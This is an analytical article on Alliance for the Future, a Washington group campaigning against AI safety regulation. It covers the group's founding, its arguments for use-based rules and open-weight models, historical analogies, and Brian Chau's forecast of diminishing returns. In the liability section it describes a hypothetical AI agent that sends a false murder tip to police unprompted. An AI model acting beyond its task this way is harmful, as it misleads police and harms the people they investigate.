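# Alliance for the Future: its case against AI safety regulation, 2024 to 2026

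## The organisation and the debate it entered

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a small nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against most of the duties governments have proposed for companies that develop artificial intelligence. It launched around the beginning of March 2024 with an article on the social network X. The exact day is uncertain, but its founding manifesto quotes reporting on the late-February row over Google's Gemini model, so the text cannot be much older than the launch. In the manifesto, AFTF argues that panic and "reckless regulation" will do more harm than good, and presents itself as a voice for people who build and use AI.

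Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, chairs the board. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer with a background in mathematics and a newsletter on AI, was the group's first executive director. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page lists two more board members, Jon Askonas and Guillaume Verdon. Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware start-up, but is better known by his online name, "Based Beff Jezos". Under that name he helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible.

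AFTF is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for social welfare organisations. It may lobby on legislation without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, and it may take sides in elections as long as this is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. The group need not publish donors' names, so an outsider cannot tell whether its money comes from private individuals, technology firms or investors.

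Most such groups do have to file a public yearly return, Form 990, which shows income, spending and officers' pay. A web search turns up no such return for AFTF, but this proves little because the smallest nonprofits file only a brief electronic notice. ProPublica's database, the best-known free source of returns, omits those notices, according to a note in its entry for an unrelated group, *Alliance For Safety And Justice Action Fund*. AFTF's income and payroll are therefore unknown. The best available indication of its size is its team page, which in March 2026 listed five current members, three of them on the board, and one former member.

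### The debate of 2023 and early 2024

The manifesto complains of "a well-funded opposition", meaning AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They had worked on the subject for years with little public notice. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on the rise of e/acc, traces the field to small research groups and blogs of the 2000s and explains how the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a niche subculture to public prominence in the argument over AI.

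Two open statements set the terms of the debate. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", and this time leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. The New Atlantis finds it strange that technologists should grow so cautious about their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm, and much of e/acc's energy came from people who shared that reaction.

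No leading laboratory paused, and attention in Congress moved to licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which companies would need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress to adopt something similar, which allowed critics to object that licensing would lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves established firms, for instance by shutting out competitors. Politico's investigation of October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who expected that only a few companies would be able to cope with licensing. Raji wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy, and thought that talk of extinction distracted them. AFTF later adopted the capture argument, which people who wanted stricter rules on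 existing AI had made first.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, predicted the opposite in the same article. He argued that rules applying only to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, would impose costs on rich companies but not on small developers, because small developers build less dangerous systems. Which prediction is right depends on where a law sets its threshold and whether the threshold changes as computing gets cheaper. Not all large firms wanted licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

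The measure that took effect, Executive Order 14110, was milder. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but not to seek permission. They had to describe the training run, state who held the finished model and how they protected it, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Axios (2024) reported in late March that AI regulation was advancing mainly through the executive branch, with Congress behind.

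The manifesto's complaint about money had a basis. Open Philanthropy, financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The Politico investigation traced some of this money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. RAND, a research institute with long ties to government, received over $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biological risks. A fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy helped set up paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including one in each office of the three senators closest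 to the Senate leader's AI plans.

Meanwhile, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had written a detailed licensing proposal, shown it to about 40 congressional staff by his own count, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (December 2023) cited a Politico colleague's finding that RAND had also contributed to Biden's order.

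RAND denied that funders influence its conclusions, and the fellowship's director denied screening applicants for their views on long-term risk. Spending on this scale does not show that the worry behind it is wrong, and others besides philanthropists also paid for influence over AI policy. But a newcomer had grounds to describe the safety side as organised, wealthy and close to the drafting of rules.

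The claim that this side was winning is harder to support, because opinion in Congress was already shifting when AFTF appeared. CSET's *Worth Knowing* noted that the leaders of the House of Representatives announced a 24-member bipartisan task force on AI on 20 February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of its two chairs, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" in an April interview and said that scepticism about them was spreading. An online discussion of the news report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes the remark. AFTF was only weeks old, and its own effect on events is difficult to isolate because opinion was already moving its way.

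A later academic paper, *Position* (2025), lists the six-month pause, Biden's order and SB 1047 (a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models) among the proposals defeated by the objection that safety rules hinder innovation. At least for the order, a more direct cause was President Trump's decision to revoke it when he returned to office in January 2025.

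### Rules for developers and rules for users

Licences, pauses and reporting thresholds are all forms of developer-level regulation, which puts duties on whoever trains or releases a model before any harm occurs. AFTF wants use-based regulation, which punishes harmful acts done with AI but leaves the building of models unregulated. Its March 2025 submission to the federal government, *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information*, compares AI with the car, which American law allows while forbidding drunk driving. AFTF's *Policy Brief* for the proposed BALANCE AI Act likewise calls on legislators to hold people "responsible for their use of AI".

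Chau softened the position when Politico interviewed him the week after the launch. He said he judged proposals by their costs and benefits, and that it was not worth harming the great majority of users, who are innocent, to catch a few bad actors. He would support, or at least not oppose, a new law that targeted bad actors and barely affected anyone else. The group therefore initially objected to rules that reach everyone who builds or uses a model because somebody might misuse it, rather than to all new AI laws.

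The choice between the two approaches matters most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it or retrain it for a new purpose. The developer cannot take the weights back or, in practice, stop a user from removing the safety training. Developers who are held responsible for what others later do with a model have a strong reason not to publish its weights, whereas a use-based rule holds only the user responsible.

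Chau told Politico that he would strongly oppose anything that prevented the publication of open-weight models. He believed that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers their code and data, and probably their weights, though he acknowledged that this was disputed for weights. If the courts disagreed with him, he would still want legal protection for the publishers.

AFTF is relaxed about what counts as open source, and in practice it mostly defends open-weight models. Its 2025 submission defines open source AI as AI whose weights, code and training mechanisms are all public. Yet the same document cites the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek models as leading examples, and their makers have published the weights without the full training data. Chau had said a year earlier that he saw no single "real" form of open source and welcomed whatever a company was willing to share.

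### Effective accelerationism, and Chau's distance from it

E/acc began in May 2022, when two anonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, held a late-night audio conversation about technological progress. The Free Press reports that the first of these talks drew fewer than ten listeners and later ones as many as 10,000. A short manifesto followed in July. One of its bullet points reads "stop fighting the thermodynamic will of the universe". The founders think that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that growth is therefore in line with nature. The name is a jab at effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and time, which provides much of the funding for AI safety. Prominent investors, including Marc Andreessen, adopted the label. Forbes later identified Verdon as Beff Jezos.

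The movement's statements vary in how far they dismiss the dangers of AI. According to The New Atlantis, both founders have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, and Bayeslord called such work valuable "reliability engineering". A much more hostile article in the AI news outlet Transformer, *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, reports that Verdon has said he is indifferent to the idea of human extinction. The two reports are compatible, since a person can want reliable machines without minding if something else replaces humans in the very long run. AI safety advocates, who want to protect humanity's survival, would find that indifference disqualifying.

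The Transformer investigation dealt mainly with Chau's public comments on race and women, and Chau did not respond to its request for comment. It also called AFTF "closely linked" to e/acc. In the earlier Politico interview, the reporter had asked Chau whether it was fair to call the group an effective accelerationist nonprofit. Chau answered that e/acc has positions on the meaning of life and the grand scale of humanity, whereas he was a practical person running a practical organisation. He said he had no ill will toward the movement, but that its scope was much bigger.

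That answer separates AFTF from e/acc's cosmology but not from its politics. Chau named no policy on which the two disagree, and a founder of the movement sat on his board. The distinction still helps a reader judge the group fairly, because nothing in its case against developer-level regulation requires a belief about thermodynamics. However, the group's vocabulary has stayed close to e/acc's. In March 2026 AFTF's home page carried an essay titled "The Case for Human Centered Acceleration".

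### Changes since the launch

Chau was still executive director on 29 January 2025, when Khan (2025) introduced him in that role on a podcast. By March 2026 the group's site listed him under "Alumni", without giving a date or reason for his departure or naming a successor. Metzger signed a 28 May 2025 letter to Senate leaders as chairman (Alliance for the Future, 2025). The director's post may have been vacant by then, but the signature does not establish this, because chairmen often sign such letters.

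The page now lists two people besides the board members. Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer who specialises in computing, is "Distinguished Scholar". Neil Siefring, the senior fellow, is a former senior House of Representatives staff member with more than twenty years in policy and communications. Their backgrounds suit the group's work since early 2025, which has been mostly submissions and letters to federal officials. Many of these ask for federal preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Siefring signed for AFTF when some like-minded organisations made that request together in January 2026, in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). That spring, Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* welcomed President Trump's recommendations to Congress for a national AI law and promised further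 work on Capitol Hill "in the coming weeks and months".

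## The manifesto's arguments from principle and history

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) has based its letters and submissions to officials since 2025 on arguments from its founding manifesto. In the manifesto, the group argues from general principles of law and economics and from the history of earlier technologies, but does not answer the case for severe risk from AI. An AI safety advocate who reviewed the manifesto in March 2024 criticized that omission and accused the group of bad faith toward its opponents. Few other critics have discussed the manifesto. Transformer attacked the group's campaign claims and its director's remarks, and most other replies address views that AFTF shares with a wider camp.

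### Stagnation and work

AFTF begins by claiming that decades of stagnation are the root cause of America's greatest problems, including the loss of the American dream and a politics in which each side thinks it can gain only at the other's expense. It presents AI as the remedy. US productivity has indeed grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the previous 25 years, except for about a decade around 2000.

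Slow growth may not be the root cause. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in *The Fading American Dream* (2017) that about 90% of children born in 1940 earned more than their parents, against about half of those born in the 1980s. They calculated that restoring mid-twentieth-century growth rates would raise the later figure only to 62% if income stayed as unequally shared as it is now. Sharing the actual growth as widely as it was shared in the 1940 generation would raise it to 80%. Faster growth from AI would therefore help, but much would depend on who received the gains, which the manifesto does not address.

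The manifesto also treats its opponents as enemies of growth. It calls them "techno-nihilists", heirs of the people who wanted to stop electricity and vaccines, and says they have "billions of dollars in backing". Open Philanthropy had spent $330 million on the subject by then, well short of billions. When David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could do so too, while also posing unprecedented risks. That reply also answers AFTF's charge, because one can want most new technologies to spread quickly and still think that AI needs special care.

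AFTF aims its argument about jobs at conservatives who miss factory work. It points out that those jobs also came from new technology and replaced deadlier work such as mining. It expects AI to continue the trend by taking over tax filings, compliance paperwork and call centres, and regards the last twenty years of automation as an anomaly. Machines have removed a lot of dangerous labour over the centuries, but that record doesn't show which tasks will go next. Since 2024 AI has also moved into programming, illustration and music, which many people enjoy. The manifesto also quotes Thomas Hobbes's line that early life was "nasty, brutish and short", which is an odd choice for a group that wants less regulation, because Hobbes was arguing for strong government.

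### AI as a branch of statistics

AFTF calls AI "a process, not an object", closer to mathematical equations or a programming language than to oil or shovels. The term covers methods that one engineer could write in a night as well as models that cost billions. An agency in charge of AI would therefore have to oversee the technique's use in almost every company, as though it were regulating statistics.

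Alliance for the Future (AFTF) makes the argument more fully in *AI as a Statistical Process*, which describes machine learning as a form of statistical inference, the use of existing data to predict something unknown. People already use simpler forms to forecast elections, share prices and the spread of viruses. When such a forecast goes wrong, the law addresses the harm rather than the mathematics. For example, a firm that trades by algorithm is responsible for its losses and legal compliance, whichever algorithm it uses. AFTF concludes that regulators who know medicine or finance should handle AI in their own fields. It would ask whether any proposed law addresses a specific, measurable problem, uses the expertise of the field concerned, and fits that field's existing rules.

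This argument works well against laws that define AI loosely. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, listed "statistical approaches" among the techniques that would bring software under the law, and legislators later narrowed the definition. Chau raised the same worry with Politico, saying that lawmakers thinking only of ChatGPT may write rules that also cover logistics and routine data analysis.

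The argument is much weaker against rules with a high threshold, because they can leave ordinary statistics alone. AFTF's example of expensive traditional statistics is the American weather service's forecasting system. It says the system received a half-billion-dollar upgrade in 2020 and could then perform 24 quadrillion calculations a second. At that speed, the system would need about 130 years to reach the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order required reports.

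Sector regulators also have trouble covering general-purpose models, because such a model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it, and some of its abilities may be unknown even to its makers. *Radical Optionality* adds this difficulty to the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind fast-moving technology. Alliance for the Future (AFTF) draws the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. In its March 2025 submission to the federal government, it argued that people can so far only speculate about the risks, often wrongly, and that broad rules written without practical experience would slow research for no benefit. *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, AFTF's attack on a 2024 government report that favoured accountability at every stage of development, asks officials to intervene only where a rule is likely to achieve its stated goal. That is a reasonable demand, but if officials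 must wait for a measurable problem before making a rule, no rule could address a disaster that has not happened yet.

### Punishing the act or controlling the tool

The manifesto's central moral claim is that blame for misusing a technology belongs to the person who misuses it. If somebody commits fraud by email, the law punishes the fraudster, not the inventor of email. Nobody punishes every C++ programmer because one of them wrote malicious code. AFTF says that societies have "always" dealt with misuse in this way, and considers anything else "collective punishment". Its 2025 submission adds that if carmakers had been liable for drunk drivers and bank robbers, the modern car industry might never have existed. *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the like-minded Abundance Institute, makes the more practical argument that penalties for concrete harms are easier to adapt as technology changes.

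The word "always" is wrong, because American law controls some tools as well as punishing what people do with them. Dealing in explosives requires a federal licence, and laboratories must register before holding the most dangerous pathogens. Carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards since the 1960s and can be sued over defects. None of these rules makes a manufacturer answerable for a bank robber's crimes, so AFTF's point about cars holds. AFTF's own examples are also mixed. It notes with approval that cybersecurity law assigns responsibility "both to the supplier and users" of software. American brokers that trade automatically must have controls to stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. That duty falls on the user, as AFTF would want, but it applies before any harm occurs.

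Safety advocates reply that punishment can come too late. It deters only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences, and it compensates victims only as far as the wrongdoer's assets allow. A terrorist willing to die is unlikely to be deterred, and no company could pay for a pandemic. How much this matters depends on what models can do. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, found that no model then available gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, though it warned about future models. By the summer of 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had put extra safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give serious help with biological weapons.

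The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a developer-level alternative. The government would examine each covered developer from the outset, test its models and check that its safety practices were adequate. If a threat emerged that the existing standards did not adequately address, officials could intervene under an emergency power, subject to quick court review. The proposal is a response to a position that AFTF shares, but it does not single out AFTF.

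AFTF answers that the extreme scenarios lack evidence, and it dismisses much of the research behind them as "rigged experiments" by a tiny group. It could add that delay also harms people, since a medicine that arrives five years late can't help those who needed it in the meantime. Chau's test in the Politico interview, which weighs harm to innocent users against the gain from stopping bad actors, is more useful here than the manifesto's flat rule. The test's result depends on the probability of a catastrophe, and the manifesto gives no estimate of it. Someone who puts it at one in a million will reject ARI's examinations, while someone who puts it at one in twenty will want them.

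#### A false tip with no guilty user

The other objection to a use-based law is that AI can cause harm when no user is guilty. For example, a company testing its own AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, might give it access to the internet. The agent could then send a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website without anyone asking it to, and the company might not notice until two months later.

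It is unclear whom a use-based law would punish for the tip. Offences of false reporting generally require a person who knows that the report is false, but a court cannot prosecute the model, and nobody at the company wanted the tip sent. AFTF's preferred bill, the BALANCE AI Act, offers a solution. According to the group's brief, *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models*, those who benefit from an AI system are accountable for its outputs, and whatever a person creates with AI counts as that person's own expression. On that principle, the company would have to answer for the tip because it was running the model.

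But this company is both user and developer, and the principle is harder to defend when the two are separate. If a shopkeeper had given the model a harmless errand and it had sent the same tip, the shopkeeper would be responsible for something they neither ordered nor could have foreseen, while the company that trained the model and could correct it would owe nothing. AFTF could reply that dog owners are liable for bites they did not command, and that customers who face liability will insist on safer products. That would work if customers could judge a model's reliability before using it, but even its developer may be unable to do so.

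In either case the police might spend two months on a false lead. A duty to monitor AI agents and report such incidents within days would address that more directly than a penalty for the tip, and would place almost no burden on ordinary users. By the standard Chau gave Politico, he would have little reason to oppose it. AFTF's language has also softened since the manifesto. Its *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration* accepts "sensible guardrails" and adjustments based on evidence, though it still refers to dealing with misuses "as they arise".

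### Nuclear power, aircraft and medicines

Nuclear power is AFTF's main warning from history. The manifesto describes it as "banned as a policy choice" in the United States, and the 2025 submission attributes a near halt in construction lasting "well over half a century" to rigid, fear-driven regulation. Chau made the same comparison in the podcast *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (March 2024).

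Both statements go too far. Nuclear plants produce nearly a fifth of American electricity, and dozens of reactors entered service between 1975 and 1990. New orders did collapse, starting in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high and projects ran far over budget. Regulation played a part, because safety requirements that changed during construction forced builders to redo work and added years to projects. How much of the decline regulation explains is still disputed. The history supports a warning against unstable and costly rules, which is narrower than a warning against requiring any approval before use.

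AFTF's submission also cites the airlines' growth after the government loosened regulation in the 1970s and 1980s. But the 1978 law removed federal control of fares and routes and left safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration must still approve a new airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, and flying became both cheaper and much safer under that system. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* cites aviation safety as a field where nobody would want fifty different state standards. The example supports a single national rulebook, but aviation's rulebook includes approval before use.

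Medicines are a harder case for both sides. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The industry has remained inventive, but the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average. Economists still disagree about the size of that effect, though few deny that testing delays some useful treatments. AI would be harder to test than drugs because a drug trial measures the effect of one substance on one condition, while a general-purpose model has many uses and its successor may appear within months. Approval for AI could easily be slower or less informative than approval for drugs.

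The submission also cites Japan as a warning. It says Japan renounced Western technology in 1603 and was helpless when American warships arrived in 1853. The edicts that closed the country date from the 1630s, and Dutch traders in Nagasaki kept some Western learning flowing in. Still, a country that falls two centuries behind its rivals may lose control of its affairs. That point is relevant to a long halt to AI development by one country alone, but hardly at all to safety tests for a few models.

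AFTF concludes that the industry must act early because a crackdown is hard to reverse. In *Failing the Future*, the policy writer Anton Leicht, discussing the wider accelerationist movement rather than AFTF, agrees that bad rules are a danger but expects the movement's politics to produce them. He argues that each month accelerationists delay political action makes the eventual policies worse, because a populist backlash grows while they offer no alternative. The history of nuclear power gives his argument some support, since American regulators imposed many of their most expensive requirements in a hurry after Three Mile Island.

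### Who gains from regulation

AFTF says it wants "regulation with a scalpel, not a hammer", and opposes new agencies and licensing schemes, which it sees as tools of regulatory capture. That suspicion was reasonable in early 2024, when the head of OpenAI had recently asked Congress for a licensing scheme. But if safety rules mainly helped the largest firms, those firms should have welcomed SB 1047, the California safety bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic was a partial exception. It asked for amendments and, after getting several of them, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

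Large firms have since spent heavily on the other side. Fortune (2025) reported on Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It partly aimed to counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sludge (2025) reported that Meta would put tens of millions of dollars into a California super PAC for candidates who favour lighter rules.

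This weakens the capture argument but does not refute it. A company may fight one bill and welcome another that suits it, and compliance costs can favour big firms even when those firms would rather have no rules. But AFTF's test for capture needs to apply to proposals to limit regulation as well, because a federal law that cancels state rules and protects developers from liability would also greatly benefit established companies.

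### Security, free speech and open models

In its manifesto, AFTF claims that limits on dual-use models, those with both civilian and military uses, will cost American lives. It argues that a free civilian industry builds better technology, the armed forces draw on it, and better-equipped forces lose fewer people. AFTF says that America won the Second World War and the Cold War by accelerating such technologies, not restricting them. In fact, America did both. The government built the atomic bomb in secret, and throughout the Cold War it and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. AFTF's 2025 submission accepts export controls if they are finely tuned to hit adversaries. Such controls restrict who may have a tool before anyone has misused it, and AFTF objects to domestic rules that do the same.

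The later submission makes the security case more concrete. It cites Ukraine, where drones cause most of the casualties, and argues that no military can indefinitely shoot down $10,000 drones with missiles that cost millions. Defence against large swarms will probably need AI that acts faster than people can. This is a good reason for the armed forces to have capable models, but a weaker reason to publish those models for everyone, including the adversary.

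The manifesto's main example on free speech is the controversy over Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced historically absurd pictures in pursuit of diversity. AFTF says that government policy inflicted "extreme political biases" on the model, and that Google's technical paper cites Biden's order as a motive for its content policies. But the passage AFTF quotes explains how Google chose outside groups by their expertise, partly in areas named in the order and two other documents. It does not show that the government asked for the pictures. In July 2025, President Trump made a more direct attempt to influence models' output when he told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of ideological neutrality.

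The legal argument is more substantial. *AI as a Statistical Process* argues that a limit on distributing models is a limit on distributing software, and that the First Amendment protects software. American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. But in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even when the code also expresses something. Model weights are further from ordinary speech than code is, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them.

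AFTF supports open source for its efficiency and out of concern about concentrated power. Training a large model costs tens of millions of dollars, so publishing it saves others from paying again and lets talented people without rich employers build on it. Public scrutiny also makes faults easier to find. The manifesto quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that a handful of West Coast companies should not control systems that will hold all human knowledge. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched, cites a similar judgement from the Federal Trade Commission that open-weight models could lower costs and widen consumers' choice.

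These benefits are real, but they depend on companies that can afford the training and are willing to give away the result. Mistral, a French firm known for open models, kept its new flagship closed in February 2024, though no law required it to. AFTF's remedy is for government research agencies such as DARPA to fund open models. The comparison with open-source software also fails when it comes to repairs. A programmer who finds a bug can publish a fix for everyone, but nobody can yet find a dangerous ability in a model's weights and cleanly remove it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that openness becomes riskier as models become more capable.

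Governments may set release conditions that open-weight models cannot meet. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the administration agreed to the 2026 release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after Anthropic had demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot offer the same assurance, because users can remove such safeguards. If officials require them for release, the strongest models will come only from companies that keep their weights private. That would be close to the concentration of power that AFTF warned about, even if no company had lobbied for it.

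## The forecast of diminishing returns

The manifesto gives no probability for an AI catastrophe, but Brian Chau, AFTF's first director, had already published a related estimate. His *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at less than 5%. Chau used Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI, which is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. He probably chose 2043 because Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 on the chance of AGI by that year.

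Chau wrote the article in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 and before AFTF existed. The group later republished it on its website under his name. The argument is his own and not a formal position of the board, but it is the site's most detailed technical case against alarm about AI.

Chau thought that optimists and pessimists in Silicon Valley were both wrong to assume that AI would keep improving at its current pace or faster. He expected each source of progress to follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, and he thought most had already stagnated or would do so within ten years. On this view, fears of a machine able to overthrow governments depended on growth that would not happen.

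### The hardware argument

Chau starts with parallelization, doing many calculations at the same time. Training a model consists largely of multiplying and adding long lists and grids of numbers, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while graphics chips (GPUs), designed for drawing images, can do thousands. Nvidia made its GPUs easier to program for other purposes in 2007 and released a library for machine learning in 2014. Google announced its own specialised chips, TPUs, in 2016. Chau credits most of the hardware gains to this change of design, and much less to Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller transistors.

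A second gain came from software. Hardware cannot run programming languages directly, so other programs translate the code into basic instructions, often wastefully. Engineers removed much of the waste by writing the instructions for common machine learning operations by hand. Chau compares the old method to using a nuclear power plant to run a giant flashlight and then collecting the light with solar panels. Engineers can remove this waste only once. After that, a brilliant engineer's instructions will be only slightly faster than a competent one's. Chau adds that hand-tuning favours familiar designs, because a new kind of model runs slowly until engineers tune instructions for it.

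Chau gives few figures to show an actual slowdown. They come mainly from one comparison of Nvidia chips, in which data-centre models improved most in 2016 and 2017 and consumer models in 2019, the latest year covered. He interprets this as a peak that industry reached first and consumer products later. He also mentions reports that Google's TPUs ran 15 to 30 times faster than the standard chips of their day, but suspects they are exaggerated. He says the data are too incomplete for a definite conclusion.

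The stronger part of the argument concerns money. Chau quotes estimates from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, using 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months. One with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion and occupy a million chips for more than two years. The cost rises a hundredfold because the larger model has ten times the parameters and also needs ten times the training data. Chau says the leading laboratories had until then lacked talent more than hardware, but the cost of hardware would now limit them.

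The barrier the article describes is a price, which can fall. The article does not calculate a physical limit, despite its subtitle, *Hardware Development and the Physical Frontier*.

### Algorithms, data and alignment

Chau promised a second part on algorithms and a third on data, but neither turns up in a search. In the first part, on hardware, he says only that he expects both fields to show "similar patterns of deceleration". This is a serious gap, because the forecast holds only if all three sources of progress slow down. Chau concedes that better model designs can lower the cost of training, and that new growth in one area sometimes makes up for a slowdown in another. He considers such an offset unlikely here, but evidence about hardware alone cannot establish that.

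He gave separate reasons for not fearing misalignment, the possibility that an AI system will pursue aims its makers and users did not intend. In March 2024, on the podcast *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, he argued that many people who write about the danger rely on flawed analogies, know little about the technology, and make the public needlessly pessimistic. The complaint may be fair to some writers, but it does not fit Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's models and are among the most worried.

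Chau did not reject all safety work. His 2023 article ends by quoting Samuel Hammond and Jon Askonas (later an AFTF board member), who wanted the field to improve "the safety and reliability of the kinds of systems we are likely to deploy". Which systems are likely depends on the forecast. If AI stays close to GPT-4's level, a misaligned system can do only limited damage, and research on far more powerful systems can wait.

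### Why diminishing returns need not mean slow progress

AI developers agree with Chau that returns diminish, and they can quantify the effect. They measure a language model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss (L) falls as the computing power used in training (C) grows, following a power law, L ∝ C^(−κ). In their results κ was about 0.05, which means that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%.

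Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that the graphs in OpenAI's paper seem to show steady improvement without diminishing returns because their axes are logarithmic. Equal distances on these axes stand for equal multiples, so each step along the horizontal axis takes ten times the resources of the one before.

A made-up example shows how progress can continue anyway. Suppose a company spends $10 million training a model with a loss of 3.00. Each year it spends 2.5 times as much, and better chips and algorithms make each dollar go four times as far as the year before. Its effective computing power, which counts these efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware, then grows tenfold a year.

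| Year | Spending | Work per dollar | Effective computing power | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | $25 million | 4 | 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | $62.5 million | 16 | 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 3 | $156 million | 64 | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Returns do diminish. The third year adds a hundred times as much effective computing power as the first but reduces the loss by a smaller amount. The loss still falls by 11% every year, and the company pays $156 million for a result that would have cost $10 billion without the gains in efficiency. Progress slows sharply only if spending or efficiency stops growing so fast. Chau's forecast therefore depends on how long both can keep growing at this rate, which cannot be inferred from diminishing returns alone.

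Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Paper on The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes research by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, who argue that returns may shrink on single steps without shrinking on long tasks. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. That improvement is less than one percentage point per step and would look trivial on a test of single steps.

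### Objections at the time

Chau also posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many AI safety advocates write. One reader replied at length that the chip comparison was weak evidence in either direction, because it rested on four data points, with industrial progress slowing and consumer progress speeding up. A longer record showed that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades. The reader saw no argument for Chau's claim that the easy gains from hand-tuned instructions were gone, and expected AI programming assistants to take over some of the tuning, which would also help new designs compete with familiar ones.

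The reader cited estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, not counting improvements in chips. Spending on a training run might never exceed $10 billion, but investors might put up $100 billion if AI became very profitable.

The reader nevertheless thought a slowdown was possible, "perhaps even likely", but wanted safety work to cover the whole range of outcomes because human-level AI might still arrive within a few years. The reader considered the fast outcomes the most dangerous and the most neglected. Chau had instead asked effective altruists to significantly lower their estimates of AGI's speed and likelihood. No reply from him appears in the thread.

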